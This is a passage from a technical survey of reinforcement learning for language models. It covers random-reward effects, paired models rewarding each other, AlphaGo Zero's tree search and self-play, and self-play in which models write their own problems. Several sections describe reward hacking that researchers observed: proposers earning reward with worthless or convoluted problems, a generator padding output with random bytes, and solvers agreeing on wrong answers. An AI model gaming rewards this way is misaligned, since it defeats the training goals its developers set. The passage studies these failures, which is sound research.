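One explanation is that training strengthened a useful behavior learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run it. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin its answers by stating that it would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training, which supports this explanation. The same opening lowered the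 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

It is less obvious why random rewards would strengthen any habit, since the average advantage is zero. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to clipping. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the clipping limits for a token with a probability of 0.9 are 0.72 and 1.08. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, clipping can limit the token's fall but not its rise, so likely tokens tend to gain probability. When the researchers removed clipping, performance no longer improved reliably, and it rose or fell by chance from run to run.

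Others blame the contamination of MATH-500 described earlier. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the official chat format sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models, which means much of the apparent gain only restores what the models could do without that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo.

Later work suggests that neither explanation is complete. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe was new to Qwen2.5-Math, and concluded that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

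Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic problems to avoid contamination. They compared a version of the model from the end of its general pretraining with one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more selective data. Both then trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the later version, that version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the attempts and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version was ready to learn.

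In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, one of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The highest scores should be read with caution, because the researchers could identify the best run only by checking answers. But the average gains show that random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family on problems it has not memorized.

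The cause is still disputed, but before crediting a reward for an improvement, developers should repeat the training with random rewards, using several random seeds, and test at least one other model family. In the table above, majority-vote rewards produced a gain only 5.7 points larger than coin-flip rewards did, and rewards for correct answers produced a gain 7.7 points larger. These differences are better estimates of what the model learned from the rewards than the full gains of 27.1 and 29.1 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also recommend a simple check that the trained model beats the original model when the original is given a good prompt.

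### Models that reward each other

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains two models using each other's answers, because rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer reinforces its mistakes. Each model makes 12 attempts at a problem and earns rewards for matching the other's majority answer. The models share no parameters, and ideally come from different families so that they make different mistakes.

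The method can succeed on some problems where voting alone would fail. In a simplified analysis that treats all wrong answers as the same answer, a model that trains on its own votes converges on the right answer only if it starts out right more than half the time. With two models, both converge on the right answer if their initial success rates add up to more than 100%. The model in the earlier example was right 31% of the time, so its partner would have to be right more than 69% of the time.

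If the two models' rates of correct answers add up to less than 1, both converge on the wrong answer. A model that is right 60% of the time would learn the right answer on its own, but when paired with a model that is right 30% of the time, it learns the wrong one. So pairing also increases the number of problems on which both models fail.

In practice the results were good. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks of mathematics, code and science after training on math problems:

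| Model | Before training | Correct answers | TTRL | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 57.9 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 47.7 |

Each Qwen model trained with the Llama model listed below it, and one model in each pair saw questions that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded. The lead over training with correct answers is fragile. For Qwen2.5-7B, it comes entirely from GPQA, and training with correct answers was slightly ahead on average over the other six benchmarks. The lead over TTRL is more convincing. When Yang and colleagues trained the models in each pair separately with TTRL and gave both methods equal computation, the Co-RL pairs' combined votes still scored 2.0 and 2.6 points higher on mathematics. They reported no random-reward control, but they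 did test two model families.

The benefit seems to come from diversity. By the end of training, two models from the same family gave the same majority answer on 79.8% of problems, compared with 60.4% for models from different families with reworded questions. Across twelve runs, pairs that agreed less gained more over TTRL.

Whether diversity removes the limit on self-reward or only delays it depends on the errors the models share. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same wrong answer to 1.8% of 500 problems, compared with 5.2% for two samples from the Qwen model. Diversity makes shared errors rarer, but neither model can correct the ones that remain, and the analysis predicts that training will reinforce them. TTRL collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B while Co-RL stayed stable, but the runs made only two passes through the data, and He and colleagues' most stable single-model runs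 lasted about four. The evidence so far therefore supports the view that diversity delays the limit. A stronger test would train the pairs for much longer and use known answers to track how often both models settle on the same mistake.

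## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combined self-play with search

A vote among a model's own answers cannot correct an error that most of them share. Programs that play board games also learn from their own output, but the rules of the game determine the winner, so a program that misjudges a position eventually loses games because of it. The best-known of these programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, come from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They combine *self-play*, in which a program plays against itself, with *tree search*, in which it examines possible continuations before each move.

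### From human games to none

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly $10^{360}$ possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) used two neural networks to search only a small fraction of them. A policy network gives each move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game.

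AlphaGo's policy network first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. It then played earlier versions of itself, and policy-gradient updates made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80% of games. The human-trained network worked better in the search, however, even though it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning settles on a single best one.

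AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It also dropped handcrafted descriptions of the board, merged AlphaGo's two networks into one, and evaluated positions without playing games out to the end.

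AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it won a match against that version 100–0. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games:

| Program | Learned from human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
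| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | – | 3,055 |

On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11. The match does not isolate the effect of the human games, because AlphaGo Master also used handcrafted features. A cleaner test used a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, trained only to imitate human players. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught one (54.3% against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its first 24 hours of training. Imitation alone was clearly worse than self-play, though human games might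 still make a good starting point.

### One simulation, step by step

The search method is *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS). The current position is the root of a tree, each branch is a legal move, and each move leads to a position with branches of its own. For every move in the tree, the program stores a visit count $N$, an average value $Q$ between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), and a prior $P$, which is the probability that the network gave the move before any search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation has four steps:

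1. Select. Start at the root and keep taking the move with the highest score until the path reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand. Add a branch for each legal move there, with the network's probabilities as priors.
3. Evaluate. Take the network's estimate of who will win from that position. (The original AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end.)
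4. Back up. Return along the path to the root, adding 1 to each move's visit count and including the new estimate in its average value. The sign changes at every move, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The score in the first step is the move's average value plus a bonus:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(a)}$$

$N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and the constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. The bonus grows with the prior and shrinks as a move collects visits. Suppose there have been 40 visits so far and $c$ is 1.5:

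| Move | Value | Prior | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The search tries B, even though A has the better average, because the network rated B highly and the search has visited it only 10 times. If neither average changed, B would get 31 visits in a row before A scored higher again. Normally the averages do change, and if B led to bad positions, its average would fall and the search would switch away from it sooner.

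With more simulations, the bonuses shrink and the values matter more. If the values of A and B stayed fixed through all 1,600 simulations and the search ignored every other move, A would finish with about 80% of the visits and B with about 20%, even though the network had given B three times the probability of A.

In a match, the program then plays the most visited move. In training, AlphaGo Zero picked each of the first 30 moves at random in proportion to its visits, so that the games would differ. It also mixed random noise into the priors at the root, which gave even moves to which the network assigned very low probability a chance of being tried.

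### Training the network on its own search

The search usually picks stronger moves than the network would on its own, so AlphaGo Zero trains the network to imitate the search. Each position from a finished game comes with two targets. One is $\pi$, the share of visits that each move received. The other is $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The network outputs move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, and training minimizes

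$$(z-v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a)$$

along with a small penalty on large parameters. In the example above, the second part is 1.39 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network had put the position's value at 0.3 and the player then lost, the first part would be $(-1-0.3)^2$, or 1.69. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search provides better targets.

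Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo in 2026, explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* episode why training on search results works better than copying the winner's moves. Suppose two evenly matched policies play 100 games of 300 moves each, and one wins 51. Fifty of those wins are luck, and the other came from happening to find one move better than its usual choice. Copying the winners would reinforce that move along with thousands that made no difference. Search examines each position separately, so it can give the network an improved target for all 30,000 moves, including the losing side's, without identifying which move won the game.

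Learning from game results alone can work because the noise averages out over enough games, as the original AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage showed. But it takes many games to learn what a search can reveal about one position in less than a second. Reasoning models have the same problem when training applies one advantage to every token of a long answer.

However, search is not guaranteed to improve on the network. If the values at the ends of the branches are wrong, the backup step carries the errors to the root. With too few simulations, the visit counts are also unreliable. Jang gives the example of a program that always resigns lost games. Its training data then contain few finished endgames, so the network can lose its ability to evaluate them. Jang suggests playing 10% of games to the end without resigning. When training starts from random play, search helps very little at first, and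 most of the progress comes from learning who wins in nearly finished positions. Later searches use that knowledge to evaluate positions from earlier in the game.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same scheme in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it *expert iteration*. A slow expert, usually a tree search, finds good moves in particular positions. A fast apprentice, usually a neural network, learns to imitate the expert and generalizes to positions the expert never searched. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches, so the expert improves each round, unlike the fixed teacher in ordinary imitation learning.

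They tested expert iteration on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger play faster than REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that learns from wins and losses. It also improved steadily and varied little between runs. This supports Jang's argument, although the experiment covered only one game on a small 9 × 9 board.

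Another experiment shows why visit shares make a good target. One network learned to predict only the move the search chose, and another learned the visit shares of all the moves. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Training on visit shares penalizes the network less for confusing two nearly equal moves, so training can focus on the choices that matter.

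The apprentice network also made the expert search much stronger. Search guided by the network won 97% of games against the same search without it, while doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%.

Fine-tuning a language model on its own correct attempts, as in *STaR*, is similar, but it uses sampling and an answer check instead of tree search.

### What self-play adds

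Self-play gives the program an opponent of its own strength. A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and a value network trained on those games would learn to predict a loss from every position. Between equal players, either side can win, so the results help distinguish good positions from bad ones. GRPO needs a mixture of right and wrong attempts at a problem for much the same reason. The opponent also improves with the program, so nobody has to select harder problems as training goes on.

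A program trained by self-play risks learning to beat only itself. To avoid this, the original AlphaGo played against a pool of its earlier versions. AlphaGo Zero generated games with a new network only after that network had won more than 55% of 400 games against the previous best. Anthony and colleagues think search also protects against the problem, because it considers several replies to each move and not just the one the current opponent favors.

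Another advantage of games like Go is that, with two opposed players and no hidden information, they have a best strategy that no opponent can exploit. A program that gets closer to this strategy is doing more than adapting to one rival. Ratings from self-play can still be unrealistically high, so Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against people when they calculated Elo ratings.

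Self-play also needs a reliable result, which the rules of the game provide. AlphaGo Zero scored its training games under a version of the rules that lets a computer count every final position without ambiguity. Winning is both the reward and the goal, so there is no gap between them that a system could exploit through reward hacking, as it could with a reward model or an incomplete set of tests.

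### Chess, shogi and learned rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each. Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the game, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training positions. AlphaZero did not do this because it does not work in chess. AlphaZero also allowed for draws, and it updated one network continually without testing each new version against the last.

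AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after 4 hours of training, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, after less than 2 hours. Training was short, but it used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games. For Go, the AlphaZero paper reports that the program passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours, while DeepMind (2018) later gave a figure of 30 hours.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It beat Elmo 90 times, with 2 draws and 8 losses, and won 60 games to 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its network must have been far better at choosing which to examine.

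The Stockfish match had fixed thinking time at one minute per move, so neither program could save time for difficult positions. In a later match Stockfish managed its own time, and AlphaZero still won, by 574.5 points to 425.5, as McGourty (2018) reported in *AlphaZero really is that good*.

AlphaZero needed the rules of the game to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which instead learns a model of the game and uses it to search. A network converts the board or screen into an internal state, then predicts how that state will change after each move. MuZero was still superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and achieved the best results at the time on Atari video games.

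### The conditions that made it work

The method relies on five features of these games:

| Condition | How the method uses it |
|---|---|
| Exact rules | The search can work out the position after any sequence of moves without playing a real game. |
| Few legal moves | Simulations return to the same moves often enough for their visit counts and average values to be useful. Go has at most 362 choices, including a pass. |
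| A clear winner | The value network learns from correct results. |
| Cheap simulation | The program can afford 1,600 simulations per move over millions of games. |
| Two sides with opposed interests | A copy of the program can serve as the opponent, and a position's value for one player is the negative of its value for the other. |

MuZero showed that a program can learn the rules well enough to search with them, but it still had to learn from real games with reliable results. Chess showed that draws do no harm. Hidden information is a bigger obstacle. In poker, the current state of the table is not enough to choose a move, because the value of a hand depends partly on an opponent's earlier bluffs, as the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) notes. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described their approach as most directly suited to games with opposing players and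 no hidden information. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, likewise limits its claim of superhuman learning and reasoning to board games of this type.

Exact rules also make a search easy to check, since anyone can replay its moves. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used this property in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* to turn search records from board games into training text for a language model. Searching over text is much harder, because a half-written solution can continue in practically unlimited ways and its chance of success is hard to judge.

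## Self-play in which language models set their own problems

When a program plays Go against itself, its copy is a well-matched opponent. Solving a mathematics problem involves no opponent, so in most self-play for language models, the model writes the problems as well as solving them. Developers hope that this will remove the need for human-made problem collections, and that the problems will get harder as the model improves.

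### Three methods with one name

Researchers use "self-play" for three different methods:

- **Playing a game.** In SPIRAL (2025), a language model plays two-player games against itself over many turns. As in AlphaZero, the rules decide who wins, but people must design the games, and the skills must carry over to other tasks. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, report that SPIRAL raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on seven math benchmarks from 42.6 to 47.0.
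- **Setting problems.** A *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* answers them. Both are usually the same model or start as copies of it. The rest of this section is about this method.
- **Contrasting answers.** SPIN (2024) trains a model to prefer human-written answers to the ones its previous version wrote, then repeats the process with the new version. The model's own probabilities serve as the reward, as in DPO. SPIN still needs human answers, and it has nothing left to teach once the model's answers are indistinguishable from them.

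### The proposer–solver loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built one of the best-known versions. A single model plays both roles, and every task concerns a short Python program:

1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program returns a result without an error, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output both times. That output becomes the stored answer.
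3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks the attempts.
4. The proposer earns a reward for a task of suitable difficulty, and the solver earns one for each correct answer. One update trains the model on both.

Suppose the program sorts a list and returns the second number, and the input is [5, 2, 9]. Python returns 5. The solver may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that produces 5, such as [5, 2, 9] or [1, 5, 7]. In a third type of task, the solver is given several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write a program that also works on hidden examples. The process started from one program, which returned its input unchanged.

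### Rewarding the right difficulty

If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer in Absolute Zero earns

$$r = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had no stored answers to compare with, so their reward depends on agreement. If $s$ is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the formula, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) restates it, is

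$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, used stored answers and a reward of $\exp(-(v-0.25)^2/0.02)$, where $v = p(1-p)$ is the variance of the right-or-wrong results. With 8 attempts, the three rewards are:

| Attempts that are right (for R-Zero, that agree) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
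| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

All three formulas steer the proposer away from problems that the solver always or never gets right, because GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of equal rewards. Problems that the solver gets right about half the time also produce the largest updates. With 4 of 8 attempts right, the sizes of the eight advantages add up to 8.0, compared with 5.3 when only one is right. R-Zero and SPICE therefore aim for an even split, while Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can barely solve. When Liu and colleagues tried each reward in SPICE, the average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with SPICE's own. These results favor the even split, but they come from only one 4B model.

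None of these formulas measures whether a problem is worth solving. For a question about the result of a coin toss, about half of the attempts will give the same answer, so R-Zero's formula gives the proposer nearly the full reward. The proposer also earns full reward when half of the attempts share the same wrong answer. Absolute Zero removes most random tasks by checking that a program gives the same output twice.

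A proposer could also keep earning the reward by repeating one good question. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes how R-Zero discourages this by grouping questions with similar wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward for each question in it. In a batch of 100, a question in a group of 20 loses 0.2.

### Absolute Zero against human problems

Zhao and colleagues compared their models with others that had ordinary RLVR on human-selected problems. The averages cover three programming and six mathematics benchmarks:

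| Starting model | Training | Code | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| | RLVR, 8,500 math problems | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| | RLVR, 57,000 math problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| | RLVR, 22,000 code problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
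| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 28.5 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| | Absolute Zero | 31.6 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| | RLVR, math problems | 33.7 | 7.2 | 20.5 |

The coder model's average of 50.4 was the highest in the comparison, 1.8 points above the best RLVR model, but the two were trained from different base models. When both methods started from the same model, the best RLVR run beat Absolute Zero on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, while Absolute Zero was well ahead on the coder model. In mathematics, the coder model trailed three of the four models trained on human math problems, which scored between 41.6 and 45.8. Practice on self-written code tasks still raised its math average by a striking 15 points.

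Some of that gain probably comes from skill the model already had. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to both Absolute Zero models. But the gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for a 3B coder model to 13.2 for a 14B one.

When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 when both were trained. Training the proposer therefore accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more. Without them the average fell to 43.8, perhaps because the new tasks were less varied.

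### R-Zero and SPICE

R-Zero does not use Python. It starts with two copies of a base model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them in turn. The proposer trains for a few steps against a frozen solver, then writes a new set of questions. R-Zero labels each question with the solver's most common answer, as in TTRL, and trains the solver on the questions of intermediate difficulty.

According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1, and Qwen3-8B-Base's from 49.2 to 54.7. Most of the 4B model's gain came in the first round, which raised its score to 48.1. Training on questions from an untrained proposer raised the 4B model's score only to 44.4, so training the proposer mattered a good deal here. These results compare R-Zero with the base model and an untrained proposer, and don't show how it would compare with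 RLVR on human problems.

SPICE bases its questions on documents. The proposer reads one of 20,000 passages and writes a question with an answer from it, and the solver must answer without seeing the passage. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter at training step 50. At step 480, it used the same passage to write a question about how far away a star must be for an imaginary planet's moon to cover it exactly, which requires comparing ratios.

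Liu and colleagues ran several methods on four base models and averaged the results over eleven benchmarks:

| Base model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

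SPICE scored highest on all four models. In a separate comparison on the 4B model, it scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents account for a good part of the gain. Liu and colleagues also say that SPICE beats standard RLVR, but the closest comparison in their results is with a run in which a larger Qwen model wrote the questions. That does not show how SPICE compares with training on good human problems.

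SPICE's documents do not guarantee correct labels. The proposer chooses the answer, and SPICE checks only that the question and answer have the right format. If the proposer misreads a passage, training can therefore reward a wrong answer.

### Why R-Zero gets worse

R-Zero's progress does not last. Li and colleagues ran it for five rounds, and the 4B model's math average fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to its starting score. The 8B model ended at 53.1, down from 54.7. Liu and colleagues list Language Self-Play, another 2025 method that uses no training data, among the methods that plateau or collapse.

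One cause is inaccurate labels. Liu and colleagues report that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63%. VentureBeat explains that the majority vote becomes less reliable as the proposer's questions get harder. The solver therefore trains on less accurate labels as the proposer improves.

Another cause, according to Li and colleagues, is repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses. The penalty compares only questions in the same batch, so the proposer can repeat questions from earlier rounds. It also compares wording, so a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits looks different from one about the wheels of cars, although the same equations solve both. During training, the penalty fell while real repetition rose. GPT-4o judged 71% of new questions equivalent to an earlier one at first, and 84% later.

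Their fix, R-Diverse, keeps a record of earlier questions and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To compare questions by solution method rather than wording, one outside model writes a Python solution to each question, using neutral variable names, and another measures how similar the solutions are. The solver also revisits old questions, which make up 30% of its training data.

With these changes, the 4B model reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the record of earlier questions lowered the score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. R-Diverse still labels questions by majority vote, so unreliable labels cannot be the whole reason for R-Zero's decline. But five rounds amount to only 75 solver updates, too few to show that the improvement would continue.

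### Filtering the problems

Most proposed remedies for collapse change the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that it matters more which problems enter training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output, and varied three things:

- The filter either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or admitted any response in a readable format.
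- The solver's reward came either from the true output or from agreement. In the second case, if 12 of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of the 12 earned 0.75.
- The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, which they measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer had claimed.

They repeated the experiment on a twin task in a tiny language of 15 operations, such as addition and choosing the larger of two numbers. In this language every valid expression has exactly one integer as its result, and the model cannot have seen the language in pretraining. The last two columns give accuracy after training:

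| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
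| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every run with the filter learned, and every run without it fell below 1% accuracy, whatever the reward. Comparing Python with the twin language distinguishes two causes of this drop. When the solver's reward depended on agreement, removing the filter hurt in both languages. The solver's attempts converged on the same answers, right or wrong, and within about 200 steps on Python nearly every attempt earned full reward while almost none was correct. When the reward used the true output, removing the filter hurt only on Python. There the proposer wrote programs whose output could change from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number, so the solver could no longer learn anything from the true output. The proposer cannot write such programs in the twin language, and the solver there stayed near its starting accuracy.

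The filter therefore guarantees that each problem has one definite answer, and it is less necessary in a language that already guarantees this. The results also don't establish that agreement is a safe reward once the filter is on, because the runs lasted at most 700 steps, while He and colleagues' most stable runs with intrinsic rewards took about 1,000 steps to collapse.

Pu and colleagues also describe a paradox. Without the filter, and with agreement as the solver's reward, the model collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output, even though this gave the proposer better information. They attribute this to the proposer writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge sooner, while the solver's reward doesn't require the shared answer to be correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly a difference in how fast two Python runs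 collapsed. On the twin task, the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

Filtering prevents collapse, but it does not keep the model improving indefinitely. With the strict filter and true outputs for both rewards, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until step 440, then stopped improving. Late in one filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were both valid and of suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

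### Self-play in formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean is a more reliable environment than Python. The proposer writes a theorem, the solver writes a proof, and Lean checks the proof without needing a stored answer. STP (Dong and Ma, 2025) uses this form of self-play, and its proposer bases new theorems on ones the solver has already proved.

A checker cannot tell whether a theorem is worth proving. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that over long runs the proposer learns to write artificially complicated theorems that earn reward without helping the solver. Their method, self-guided self-play, starts from 3,323 target theorems and adds a third role, the guide:

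1. The solver makes 8 attempts at each target.
2. For each target it has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but easier theorem.
3. The solver also attempts these new theorems, and Lean checks all the proofs.
4. The guide rates each new theorem on how relevant it is to its target and how simply it is stated.
5. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is 1 minus the solve rate. The difficulty score is zero if no attempt succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch.

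Suppose the solver proves a clear, relevant theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, for a difficulty score of 0.75, and the guide scores the theorem 0.9. The proposer's reward is 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. Now suppose the solver proves a convoluted theorem in only 1 of 8 attempts and the guide scores it 0.2. Its difficulty score is higher, about 0.88, but the proposer's reward is only about 0.18.

All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. After 200 rounds, the solver had proved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same model proved with four attempts at each. However, the solver had trained on the same theorems throughout and made about 1,600 attempts at each, and a target counted as proved if any attempt had succeeded. The result therefore does not mean that the 7B model had become better than the larger model at proving new theorems.

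Bailey and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. They first tested three such methods and used the best as their baseline. In fewer than 80 rounds, self-guided self-play passed the level at which they estimated the baseline would stop improving, and its own estimated limit was 7% higher. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never solved, but this figure doesn't measure its overall lead, because the baseline scores zero on those targets by definition. Self-guided self-play overtook STP after about a million attempts.

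The researchers then removed parts of the method:

- Without the guide, the estimated limit fell from 67.1% to 65.5% of the targets. The proposer wrote more usable theorems than before, but over 80% of them came to have conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets.
- Without either the guide or the targets to work from, self-play did no better than the baseline.
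- With an untrained proposer, the approach that AlphaProof used, self-play beat the baseline but did worse than the version without a guide, because the solver soon mastered everything the proposer tended to write.

Working toward real targets thus mattered more than the guide. The guide improved results by 1.6 points, only slightly more than the 1.1 points by which the estimates vary, although the version with a guide was ahead throughout training.

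### Self-play from random initialization

All the systems described so far start from a pretrained model, so they cannot show what self-play could teach on its own. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) starts with two small, randomly initialized networks. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and the learner trains to predict the byte sequences those programs output.

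The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for sequences that were hard to predict, but it could then earn unlimited reward by adding random bytes. This is the coin-toss problem again. They settled on a reward for learning progress:

$$r = \big|\big\langle \nabla_\theta L(y),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{half}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \big\rangle\big|$$

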